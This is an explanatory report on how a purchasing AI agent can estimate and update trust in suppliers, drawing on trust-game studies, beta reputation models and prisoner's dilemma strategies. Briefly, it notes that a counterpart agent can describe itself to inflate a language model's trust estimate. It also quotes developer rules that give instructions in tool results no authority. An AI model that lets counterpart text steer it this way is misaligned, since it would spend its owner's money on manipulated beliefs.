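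In those games, the trustees did not know that trustors might never learn of a betrayal, and 66% of them betrayed. When Aimone and Houser reran the random-draw version and explained the rules to everyone, 85% of trustees betrayed. The average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, below the safe $5, and only 59% of trustors took the risk. Aimone and Houser conclude that trustees hold back from betrayal partly to spare a partner's feelings, so groups that include betrayal-averse people are more honest and trade more profitably.

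The researchers did not compare groups with more and fewer betrayal-averse members, so the benefit to groups is an inference from how trustees behaved. That behavior may also have another explanation. Trustees who were told about the random draw knew that their choice would not decide their own partner's payment, and it may be easier to harm an unknown member of a crowd than a particular person. Under either explanation, trustees behaved better when their choice would affect a specific person who would know whom to blame.

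### Promises, apologies and lies

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested whether words can repair trust after a betrayal. In each round, each of the 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a counterpart, who would then receive $18 and decide how much to return. The counterpart was fictional, and was set to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants saw its decision every round, even if they had kept their money.

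The counterpart also lied to half the participants. Before the first round it offered to return $12, and before the second it said it would really do so this time. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the counterpart would return $9 in every round from then on. Others received an apology that admitted fault and expressed regret but offered no explanation or compensation. The rest received both messages or neither.

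The counterpart's average earnings per round in rounds 3 to 6 show how far trust recovered. The average would have been $9 if every participant had passed the money every time.

| Message before round 3 | No earlier lies | After two lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.20 | $3.31 |
| Apology | $5.71 | $3.58 |
| Promise | $7.77 | $4.25 |
| Promise and apology | $7.26 | $4.65 |

When the counterpart had not lied, the promise raised the share of participants who passed in round 3 by 58 percentage points. By round 6, the advantage had shrunk to 7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. It shrank because participants who had received no message had also seen the counterpart return $9 several times. Good conduct was enough to restore trust, and the promise mainly sped up the recovery. The apology had no significant effect.

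Lies did lasting damage. Among participants who received no later message, those who had been lied to were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in round 6 than those whose counterpart had treated them the same way without sending any message. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. They base "never" on a curve fitted to a few rounds and extended indefinitely, so a longer record of good conduct might still close the gap. The lies had also persuaded more people to pass in round 2, so the deceived participants had lost more money.

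The lies were profitable at first. Averaged over the later messages, a lying counterpart would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one that cheated silently. In the next four rounds, it would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. The liar would have been about $3 behind after six rounds, but $7 ahead if it had left after the second. A supplier's promise is therefore worth less if the supplier could easily disappear or return under another name.

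The design also made trust easier to restore than it usually is. A firm that stops ordering from a supplier does not see the complete deliveries it would have received.

### Early and late breaches

The counterpart in Schweitzer and colleagues' study cheated at the start, which may be the worst time to do it. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) reports two experiments, with 246 students, that varied the timing. Each student played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program, believing it was another person. The program defected twice in a row, at one of three points or not at all, and then cooperated for 30 rounds. After 20 of these, the researchers announced that ten rounds remained. The table shows how often students cooperated in those last ten.

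| When the program defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Two defections at the start still reduced the students' cooperation after 20 rounds of good conduct, but the same two defections did little lasting harm when they followed ten good rounds. A simple count of past moves cannot explain this difference. When the last ten rounds began, the program had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds (91%) with the early-breach group and 30 of 32 (94%) with the late-breach group, a much smaller difference than the one in the students' behaviour.

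The second experiment suggests that first impressions were responsible. Students who faced defection right away formed a worse opinion of the other player, and this opinion statistically accounted for their lower cooperation later. They were also angrier, but the anger faded and did not explain their final choices.

Cooperation is an imperfect measure of trust here, because some of the students who defected may have been taking revenge or exploiting a harmless opponent. Students' questionnaire answers in the first experiment only partly support the main result. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program's trustworthiness at 4.6 after an immediate breach, 5.1 after a late one and 6.3 if it had never defected. A late breach therefore lowered the program's trustworthiness rating even though cooperation recovered. In the last round, when nobody could retaliate, students who had experienced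 any breach cooperated less than those who had not. That difference appears only when Lount and colleagues combine both experiments, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

Earlier research conflicts on whether early or late betrayals do more harm. Lount and colleagues cite a 1967 study by Komorita and Mechling in which cooperation returned more slowly after early defections. But Bottom and colleagues found in 2002 that two defections provoked stronger emotions and reduced cooperation more when they followed 15 cooperative rounds than when they followed five. They did not test a breach in the first round, so both findings could be right if a bad start prevents trust from forming and a betrayal after a long good record comes as a shock. Bottom and colleagues also found that apologies could help. Lount and colleagues suggest that the apology in Schweitzer's experiment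 may have failed because there was no earlier relationship to restore.

### Failures of competence and of integrity

A supplier that delivers less than was ordered may be careless or dishonest, and people respond differently to the two. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and others, in which participants took the role of a manager and watched a recorded job interview. The applicant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Participants trusted her more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was incompetence, but less if it was a breach of integrity.

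One plausible reason is that an apology both admits guilt and signals a wish to improve. An accountant who has made a mistake can learn the rule she got wrong, but if she admits to cheating, employers learn something about her character that training will not fix. However, nobody in this experiment had lost money to the applicant, and her apology included a promise that it would not happen again. Schweitzer and colleagues tested apologies and promises separately on people who had suffered a loss, and found that the promise, rather than the apology, restored trust.

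The distinction matters for the seals order because the only risk from a careless supplier is another shortage, while a dishonest one might someday keep a whole payment and deliver nothing. But a dishonest sales agent would also have blamed a miscount, and if a purchasing agent always forgave incompetence, dishonest counterparts would learn to use it as an excuse.

A supplier's deliveries can be better evidence than its excuse that it miscounted. A supplier that miscounts honestly should sometimes send too many seals. If every error favours the supplier, or if errors occur only in orders too large for the customer to count, the excuse is hard to believe. The supplier can also describe what went wrong and what it has changed, and the customer can check both.

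### What an agent should copy

An agent has good reason to copy the strongest habit in these experiments and give a counterpart's conduct more weight than its group, manner or apologies. It should also treat a lie as more serious than an equal loss without one, because a lie casts doubt on the counterpart's other statements, which the agent may have to rely on when it cannot count the seals itself. But a falsehood from an AI counterpart is weaker evidence of bad intent, as the pointless story about moving in Project Deal showed. The counterpart's owner might be honest, so the sensible response would be to verify what the counterpart writes rather than assume a plan to cheat.

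It is harder to judge whether people are right to accept promises so readily. Participants who received a promise and had not been lied to earlier earned $8.49 a round in rounds 3 to 6, compared with $7.60 for those who received no message, so they gained by believing it. But Schweitzer and colleagues had decided in advance that the counterpart would keep its word. A program can easily produce a sincere-sounding promise whether or not it will keep it. An agent should give more weight to a promise that is expensive to break, such as an agreement to refund twice the price of every missing seal.

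Some human habits protect feelings that an agent need not have. Suppose an agent faces the $15 or $8 gamble and knows that 45% of trustees are honest. Trusting is worth $11.15 on average, but a person who trusts only if at least 55% are honest would keep the safe $10. An agent that copied this person would give up an average of $1.15 of its owner's money to avoid an emotion. The owner may well hate being cheated and be willing to pay for protection from it, in which case the owner can tell the agent to treat this as part of the owner's tolerance for loss. An agent also doesn't need to trust someone just because distrust would be awkward, so it can ask every supplier for an inspection.

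Agents have little reason to judge early failures as harshly as people do. A supplier's first orders may be the most likely to go wrong by accident, because the two firms' systems have never worked together. An agent that still held these errors against the supplier after twenty good deliveries would lose a useful partner. Early failures do justify keeping the stakes small while the agent has no other record to weigh against them. A failure after a long good record may deserve more concern than the students in Lount's study gave it if the supplier has just changed owners or replaced its sales agent with a different model.

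There is still dispute over whether an agent should act as if betrayal hurt it. Aimone and Houser's trustees were more honest when a partner could find out about a betrayal, even though they would never meet that partner again. They may have cared about another person's feelings, but a supplier has little reason to care about the feelings of a purchasing program. An agent can still make sure its counterparts know that it counts every delivery and records who was responsible. If the record affects what the agent does next, this would preserve the part of the deterrent that does not depend on sympathy.

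## Setting and updating an estimate of a counterpart's reliability

A purchasing agent that judges suppliers by their past deliveries has no record to use when a new supplier asks for payment in advance. It still needs an estimate of how likely the new supplier is to deliver, which it can compare with the break-even probability. Statisticians call this starting estimate a *prior*.

### Before the first dealing

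An agent can take its prior from the base rate, the share of similar past dealings that went well. Suppose the pump manufacturer has placed first orders with 50 suppliers and 43 delivered in full. The base rate is 86%, and an agent that starts every new supplier at that figure will be about right on average if new suppliers resemble those 50. They may not, because the firm's records cover only suppliers it chose to buy from, and one that approaches the firm unasked could be worse. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out in *The Beta Reputation System* that a dishonest trader can also erase a bad record by changing its name, so some suppliers that appear new have cheated before.

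The agent could instead base its prior on the supplier's type. Suppose 30 of the 50 were established firms and 20 were newly registered, and that 29 of the established firms and 14 of the new ones delivered in full. The priors are then 97% and 70%. Narrower types fit the new supplier better but include fewer cases. With only 20 suppliers, the 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Some types also have little to do with delivery. If a port strike once delayed three orders from the same country, an agent that sorts suppliers by country would lower its estimate for every honest firm there.

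A third possibility is good faith, where the agent assumes that any stranger is reliable until it has evidence to the contrary. This can be expensive. In the trust game with a break-even probability of 2/3, an agent that assumes 90% reliability will send money to everyone. If only 60% of trustees are reliable, it loses an average of ten cents per dollar sent. A designer who wants to give strangers a chance can keep the estimate at 60% and still let the agent send a small sum to learn more about them. An inflated estimate would lead the agent to accept large risks as well.

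### What language models expect from strangers

An agent built on a language model has expectations about strangers even if its designer never sets any. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured these expectations in 20 models. They showed a model five past rounds of a trust game, in which trustors had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and asked what fraction of the tripled money the next trustee would return. They then randomly generated five new rounds, using the model's answer as the probability that each tripled dollar was returned. The model saw only the new rounds before answering again, and this process continued for 30 steps.

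Five rounds contain little information, so at each step the model's answer moves towards what it already expected, and the original data gradually stop affecting the result. Yan and colleagues started from nine return rates between 0.1 and 0.9, and the answers usually settled within 20 steps. If a model updates as Bayes' rule requires, its answers settle on its prior.

In a meta-analysis of trust games between people, trustees returned an average of 37.2% of the tripled money, slightly more than the third a trustor needs to break even. Among the language models tested, GPT-4.1's expectations of these returns came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than people return, while the expectations of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks. Neither general ability nor skill at following instructions predicted how close a model came, so a designer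 cannot assume that a better model starts from a more accurate estimate. The tests ended in January 2026, and newer models may differ.

Yan and colleagues also varied how they described the trustor, the player who sends the money, to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's expected return was about 45% when the trustor was warm and competent, 35% when warm but incompetent, 20% when competent but cold, and 18% when neither warm nor competent. Because the descriptions were of the trustor, these results don't show how reliable GPT-4.1 would rate a warm supplier. But they show that a few words about character can move the expected return from well below break-even to well above it, and a supplier's agent can write such words about itself. It therefore seems safer to take the prior from the firm's records and store it as a number outside the language model.

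### Guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI

The rules developers publish for their models also influence how an agent treats strangers. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers negotiations in which Claude represents one person and another AI agent represents someone else. Claude should be courteous as long as the other agent is, does not have to follow its instructions, and can treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial or acts with ill intent. The good faith Claude extends here is limited to its manner. A supplier whose orders keep arriving short for no known reason might never show clear ill intent, so a purchasing agent also needs a rule for adjusting its trust gradually. For tools and websites, the document comes closer to a prior based on type. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical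 of unreliable websites.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the constitution for barely considering communication between agents. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so a designer would have to test whether Claude treats other agents as the constitution describes.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks a model to assess the trustworthiness of a tool and of any counterparty it reaches through that tool. Even a reputable tool can be risky if the counterparty seems unreliable or requests information the task does not require. It also gives no authority to instructions in tool results or quoted text unless someone with authority delegates it. Authority is separate from reliability, so a supplier with a thousand perfect deliveries still has no right to tell the purchasing agent what to buy.

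OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the spec in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the order of whose instructions take priority is fundamentally unchanged, but the list of main risks now includes manipulation by third parties. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the rules on side effects, which in the 2025 version included the advice on counterparties. None of this guidance on counterparts includes a number, and a general document could hardly supply one, since the share of reliable suppliers differs between markets.

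### Counting good and bad dealings

Jøsang and Ismail's *beta reputation model* turns a record of dealings into an estimate. It treats each dealing as good or bad, and the estimated probability that the next one will be good is

(good + 1)/(total + 2).

A counterpart with seven good dealings and one bad one gets a reliability estimate of 8/10, or 0.80, rather than 0.875, the raw share of good dealings. A counterpart with no past dealings gets an estimate of 1/2.

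Let *p* be the unknown chance that the counterpart acts well, and suppose as a prior that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *g* good dealings and *b* bad ones, Bayes' rule implies that the probability density of *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*g*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*</sup>. This is a beta distribution, and its average is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2). The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which has the same effect as if the agent had already seen one good dealing and one bad one.

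An agent with better information can replace those two imaginary dealings with *A* good and *B* bad ones, which makes the estimate (good + *A*)/(total + *A* + *B*). The ratio of *A* to *B* sets the starting estimate, and their sum determines how many real dealings it takes to outweigh it. The sum should be smaller the more counterparts differ from each other. Suppose suppliers deliver in full 90% of the time on average. If their individual rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the right sum is 8, and a stranger who fails on the first order drops from 0.90 to 0.80. If the standard deviation is twenty points, the sum is 1.25 and the same failure cuts the estimate to 0.50. The second drop is larger because a failure in that market is much better evidence that the supplier is one of the poor ones, whereas in the first market it is mostly bad luck.

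The estimate alone does not show how much evidence supports it. Under the original formula, a supplier with two good orders out of two has an estimate of 0.75, and so does one with 74 out of 98. One more failure would lower the first supplier's estimate to 0.60, but the second's only to 0.74. An agent should therefore store the counts as well as the estimate.

Dealings are often only partly good, so Jøsang and Ismail let one dealing add fractions to both the good and bad counts. They also give more weight to dealings of higher value. A delivery of 800 seals out of 1,000 could count as 0.8 good and 0.2 bad. After ten full deliveries, that would put the estimate at 0.91, whereas counting it as a complete failure would put it at 0.85. The first figure is an estimate of the share of seals that will arrive, and the second of how often an order will arrive complete. Neither measures the chance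 that the supplier will take the money and deliver nothing.

The firm could use three counts instead, for full deliveries, short deliveries and total losses, and start each at 1. After ten full deliveries and one short one, the estimates are 11/14, 2/14 and 1/14. With the earlier figures of a $150 saving, an $80 loss and a $1,000 loss, the next advance order is worth

(11 × 150 − 2 × 80 − 1 × 1,000)/14 = $35.

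The prior matters most for the kind of failure that the agent has not yet seen. This supplier has never vanished, so the 7% chance of a total loss comes entirely from the starting count. If the firm knows that total losses are rare and starts that count at 0.1, the order is worth about $106.

### Forgetting old dealings

The plain count gives a delivery from three years ago the same weight as yesterday's. The beta model assumes that each counterpart has a fixed chance of acting well (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a *forgetting factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Before each new dealing, the agent multiplies both counts by this factor, and then it adds the latest result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest dealing has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. A factor of 1 weights all dealings equally, while a factor of 0 counts only the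 last one. The agent needs to store only the two running counts.

The table shows both estimates for a counterpart that behaves well ten times and then defects repeatedly. The agent dealing with it has a break-even probability of 2/3.

| Defections after ten good dealings | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
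| 4 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The agent that forgets nothing stops trusting after five straight defections, and the other after three. The gap grows as the record gets longer. After 100 good dealings, it would take 50 straight defections to bring the first agent's estimate below 2/3, but only four to do the same to the second's.

However, forgetting limits how high the estimate can rise. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past dealings can never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect record cannot raise the estimate above 11/12, or 0.92. An agent with this factor would refuse every risk with a break-even probability of 95%, no matter how reliable the counterpart was. A lower factor also makes the estimate more sensitive to each failure. At 0.7, a long perfect record gives an estimate of 0.81, and a single failure reduces it to 0.63. A supplier that delivers 90% of its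 orders in full would then lose the agent's trust about once in every ten orders because of ordinary errors alone.

### When a failure has an explanation

The beta model counts every failure equally, whatever caused it. An agent can use Bayes' rule to account for the cause by comparing how likely the failure would have been under different assumptions about the counterpart.

Suppose 80% of counterparts are honest. Honest ones fail on 5% of orders, through mistakes such as miscounts, and dishonest ones fail on 50%. Out of 1,000 new counterparts, 800 are honest, and 40 of those will fail on the first order. The other 200 are dishonest, and 100 of them will fail. Only 40 of the 140 that fail are honest, so one failure lowers the probability that a counterpart is honest from 80% to 29%.

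Now suppose a rubber shortage makes honest suppliers fail 25% of the time and leaves the rate for dishonest ones unchanged. Then 200 honest and 100 dishonest suppliers fail, and the probability that a supplier that failed is honest falls only to 67%. With no shortage, a supplier that has failed once has a 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.50, or 63%, chance of delivering the next order in full, just below the break-even probability of 2/3. For a supplier that failed during the shortage, the chance is 80% once the shortage is over. The two suppliers have identical records, so a formula that uses only the counts would give both the same estimate.

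This calculation works only if the agent knows that the shortage is real. If it has only the supplier's word, the result can be worse than with no excuse. Suppose shortages affect one order in ten, honest suppliers mention a shortage only when it is real, and dishonest suppliers blame one every time they fail. Among the 1,000 strangers, 20 honest suppliers will fail during a real shortage and mention it, and 100 dishonest ones will offer the same excuse. An agent that cannot check would be right to put the probability of honesty at 17%. To check, an agent could look at rubber prices or ask two other suppliers whether they have stock.

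The method's accuracy depends on its assumptions. An agent that overestimates how often honest suppliers fail will keep excusing a cheat, while one that underestimates it will mistake honest suppliers for cheats in bad times. The starting share matters less as failures accumulate. An agent that began with a 99% probability that a supplier was honest would still be at 91% after one failure without a shortage, but at 50% after two.

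### Counterparts that change

A supplier may hire a careless packer, or the company behind a sales agent may replace the model overnight. An agent dealing with either one has to decide whether a failure is an accident or the start of a decline in reliability.

The simplest way to follow a changing counterpart is to move the estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + *η* × (outcome − old estimate).

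The outcome is 1 for a good dealing and 0 for a bad one, and *η* is the *learning rate*. If the estimate is 0.80 and *η* is 0.1, a failure reduces it to 0.72. The beta model works the same way, except that its learning rate is 1/(total + 3), which shrinks as the record grows. After 10 dealings it is about 8%, and after 100 it is about 1%. Forgetting stops this decline. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the rate never falls below about 8%.

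Guigon, Topel and Charpentier, in *Individual differences in dynamic belief updating during trust learning*, fitted versions of this rule to the choices of 334 people, whose transfers changed more after losses than after gains. An agent should be wary of copying that habit. Suppose it uses a learning rate of 0.3 after failures and 0.1 after successes. Its estimate for a counterpart that acts well 80% of the time will settle around

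0.1 × 0.8/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.57.

With a break-even probability of 2/3, the agent would turn down a risk that earns 20 cents on the dollar. An owner who hates losses should lower the agent's tolerance for loss instead.

A fixed learning rate has to be a compromise, because the best rate depends on how often counterparts change. The honest and dishonest suppliers from the last example can illustrate this if we call them reliable and unreliable and let them switch between the two states. An agent is 95% sure that its supplier is reliable, and the next order fails. In a stable market, with a 1% chance of a switch before each order, the probability that the supplier is reliable falls to 61%. In a volatile market, with a 20% chance, it falls to 25%. The supplier's good record is weaker evidence about its present state in the volatile market, so the agent gives more weight to the latest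 order. The agent's estimate also recovers faster there. One good order after the failure raises it from 25% to 51% in the volatile market and from 61% to 75% in the stable one.

A good learner raises its learning rate when conditions become volatile, but volatility can look much like a run of bad luck. The order of the failures helps to distinguish them. Suppose a supplier has failed on 4 of 20 orders. The plain count gives an estimate of 0.77 whatever the order of the failures. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate is 0.71 if every fifth order failed and 0.59 if the last four did. Evenly spread failures suggest a steady error rate, and an agent that reacts strongly to each one will keep dropping and returning to a supplier whose reliability hasn't changed. Four failures in a row after sixteen successes would be very unlikely if the supplier still failed only 5% of the time, so they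 suggest that it has become less reliable.

Few agents will have enough dealings with one counterpart to measure its volatility well. They can instead estimate it from the whole market, by checking how often suppliers with good records have turned bad. They can also use outside information, such as a supplier's announcement that a new model now runs its sales agent. The purchasing agent could then shrink the old counts immediately rather than wait for failures. If it cut them to a fifth, ten good dealings would give an estimate of 0.75. But an agent that shrinks the record at every minor software update would never build up an estimate.

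### Counterparts that plan ahead

All these methods assume that a counterpart's conduct may change but does not depend on what the agent will do next. But a dishonest supplier can deliver ten small orders perfectly because it hopes to receive a large advance payment. Jøsang and Ismail describe a good reputation as an asset that a fraudster can cash in.

Suppose 80% of suppliers are honest and the other 20% are planners, who handle small orders just as honest suppliers do but will keep the first payment of $1,000. After ten good small orders, the beta model gives an estimate of 0.92, which is above the 87% needed to risk $1,000 for a saving of $150, so an agent that relies on the count would pay. But planners and honest suppliers are equally likely to have produced this record, so the probability of honesty is still 80%. The payment is worth 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $1,000, or minus $80 on average.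 If only 5% of suppliers were planners, it would be worth plus $92.50. To find out which of these markets it is in, the agent needs to know what happened when other customers made large payments, since more small orders would not help.

The agent can also work out when a counterpart would profit from cheating. Suppose a supplier earns $100 on each order of 1,000 seals, and each order has a 95% chance of being followed by another. Dealing honestly is worth $100/(1 − 0.95), or $2,000, so a supplier that plans ahead would not give that up to keep a single payment of $1,000. If the firm then orders 2,500 seals for $2,500, delivering them earns the supplier $250, and the ordinary orders that may follow are worth another $1,900. The total of $2,150 is less than the $2,500 it would get by disappearing with the money. Since a supplier with the same record can be expected to deliver the smaller order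 but not the larger one, an estimate of reliability should always refer to a particular size of risk.

These sums depend on the supplier's costs and plans, which the agent can only guess at. If the supplier's profit is $200 per thousand seals, it should deliver the large order too. An agent that models its partners as planners can also become too suspicious, because it can explain any amount of good conduct as preparation for betrayal. To guard against this, the agent could assign some probability to each of three explanations (honesty, carelessness and planning) and compare how well they predict what it sees. Repeated failures on small orders would suggest carelessness, because a supplier planning a large theft would have every reason to get the small orders right.

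## Choosing how to respond to a defection

A supplier that can predict how the purchasing agent will react to a short delivery may send less when it expects the agent to keep buying. At the earlier prices, the firm breaks even if about 35% of its advance orders arrive complete. An agent that decided on each order only by estimating the chance of a complete delivery would therefore keep buying from a supplier that sent 800 seals instead of 1,000 six times out of ten. The supplier earns $100 on a full order, so each seal costs it 90 cents, and it saves $180 by leaving out 200. If a short delivery has no consequences, the supplier has no financial reason to send the full order.

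Suppose the agent instead gives its next two orders to the alternative source after every short delivery. The supplier loses $200 in profit, more than it saved by delivering short. But if the shortage was an honest miscount and the next two orders would have arrived complete, the firm gives up $300 in savings in response to an $80 loss. That isn't worthwhile unless the response makes later deliveries more reliable.

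In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a better result whatever the counterpart does, so an estimate of what the counterpart will do can never justify cooperation by itself. The only selfish reason to cooperate is that the counterpart's later moves may depend on it. Game theorists therefore study rules for responding over many rounds, and the main test of a rule is what happens after a mistake.

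### One mistake under five rules

Suppose two players, A and B, follow the same rule and cooperate for two rounds. In round 3, B means to cooperate, but an error turns its move into a defection. The table shows what follows if there are no more errors. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Rule | A's moves, rounds 1–8 | B's moves, rounds 1–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D D D | C C D D D D D D |
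| Tit for tat | C C C D C D C D | C C D C D C D C |
| Generous tit for tat (one possible run) | C C C D C C C C | C C D C D C C C |
| Contrite tit for tat | C C C D C C C C | C C D C C C C C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D C C C C | C C D D C C C C |

Under *grim trigger*, both players defect permanently after either one defects, so both earn 1 a round from round 4 on. Under *tit for tat*, each player copies the other's last move. A defects in round 4 in response to B's error, B defects in round 5 in response to A's defection, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs.

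*Generous tit for tat* also copies cooperation, but it forgives each defection with a fixed probability. If that probability is one third, an error leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives and ends the feud. *Contrite tit for tat* distinguishes justified defections from unjustified ones. B knows that it defected by mistake, so it accepts A's punishment in round 4 without retaliating. This works only if both players agree on what happened. If B shipped 1,000 seals and A miscounted them, B sees A's punishment as unprovoked and retaliates, and the two take turns defecting as they would under ordinary tit for tat.

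*Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. After the error, both players therefore defect once and then both cooperate again. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes such rules as the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), generous tit for tat is (1, *x*, 1, *x*), and win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

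The last 1 in win-stay lose-shift is a weakness because it makes the rule cooperate after every round of mutual defection. A counterpart that always defects earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. Its average of 3 is the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, so the rule hardly deters it. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) describes a 1995 test in which Wu and Axelrod ran three of these rules against the entries from one of Axelrod's tournaments, with a 1% chance of error. The generous and contrite versions of tit for tat did well, and win-stay lose-shift did poorly.

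In trade, the two sides usually move in turn, which changes the results. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that neither tit for tat nor win-stay lose-shift corrects errors when players alternate. Under tit for tat, one accidental defection makes both sides defect until the next error. They favour a rule called Forgiver, which answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the counterpart did in the meantime.

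In their simulations, cooperating gave the other player three times as many points as the cooperator gave up, and 5% of moves went wrong. Over 100 rounds, two Forgivers earned about 175 points each, compared with about 105 for two tit-for-tat players. But against a counterpart that always defected, Forgiver lost 36 points while tit for tat gained 5. When the researchers let successful rules spread from 10,000 random starting mixtures, 77% of the runs ended in a cooperative population made up mostly of Forgivers. That share fell to 33% when the other player received only twice what the cooperator gave up, and grim trigger took over in most of the other runs.

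### How much to forgive

Each tit-for-tat player loses only half a point a round to the alternating punishments in the table, because scores of 5 and 0 in turn average 2.5. A second error restores mutual cooperation if it turns the next defection into a cooperative move. But if it turns the cooperative move into a defection, both players defect and earn 1 each per round until another error starts them alternating again.

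Errors are equally likely in all three patterns, so each pattern lasts equally long on average. Any error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, and an error during alternation leads to either of the other two with equal probability. In the long run the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each one's average is

0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25.

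Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same. Rarer errors only delay the damage. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, so only a short relationship might avoid the damage.

Forgiveness prevents most of this loss, but too much of it makes cheating profitable. Suppose a generous player forgives each defection with probability *q*, and the counterpart considers defecting once and then cooperating again. The defection earns it 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the counterpart gets 0 instead of 3. The defection does not pay if

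3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2,

which means that *q* can be at most 1/3. A counterpart that always defected would earn 5*q* + (1 − *q*) a round, which stays at or below 3 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so the most generous rule that still deters cheating forgives one defection in three. With a 1% error rate, two players who both use it earn about 2.97 a round.

The derivation assumes that the counterpart cares as much about the next round as about this one. If there is a probability *w* of another round, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3*w*). At *w* = 0.9 the agent can forgive about 26% of defections, and at *w* = 2/3 it can forgive none. An agent should therefore be less generous towards a supplier that may soon leave the market. The agent also has to forgive unpredictably, because if it forgave every third short delivery, the supplier would know which orders to short.

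An agent surrounded by honest counterparts may gradually become too forgiving. In Nowak's simulations of evolving populations, cooperation usually broke down because players drifted towards rules that forgave too much, which let defectors in. Large populations with a steady supply of new rules resisted this better because the mixture of rules slowed the drift. A firm that adjusts its agent based on recent profits could make the same mistake, because punishment appears only to reduce profits while nobody is cheating.

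Longer punishment can reduce cooperation when players make errors. In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) analyse rules under which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last *K* rounds. Win-stay lose-shift is the case where *K* is 1. According to their formula, two players following the same rule with a 5% error rate cooperate 86% of the time when *K* is 1, 60% when it is 5 and 38% when it is 10. They propose a rule that starts out strict but tolerates a single lapse after a long run of coordinated rounds. Under such a rule, a supplier with a long record of full deliveries would keep its terms after one shortage, but would have to rebuild its record before another would be tolerated.

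### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Tit for tat owes much of its fame to winning both of Axelrod's tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen that originally came third won 31%. Axelrod had run the tournament only once, so he might well have announced another winner with different random numbers.

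Tit for tat also benefited from the programs it played against. The entrants knew the results of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added a few newer strategies to the original entries, tit for tat still won most often.

Tit for tat did less well when moves could go wrong. With a 1% error rate, average cooperation among the original entries fell to 65%, and the new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. It plays much like tit for tat, but can break out of alternating punishments and mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it checks how often the counterpart has cooperated and switches to defection if the counterpart seems random or mostly hostile. Knight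 and colleagues caution that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

In a larger tournament with 272 strategies and no errors, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. The winners cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker programs. A tournament score therefore depends heavily on which other programs take part. Similarly, a purchasing agent that does well against a firm's current suppliers might do badly after half of them replace their sales agents.

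### Forgiving what noise would explain

Generous tit for tat forgives at random, so it is as likely to excuse a supplier's tenth short delivery in a row as its first in a year. Hutter's *Longterm tit for tat* uses the whole record instead. It counts the rounds in which the agent cooperated and how many of them the counterpart answered by defecting. It then compares the number of these unprovoked defections with the number that errors alone would produce.

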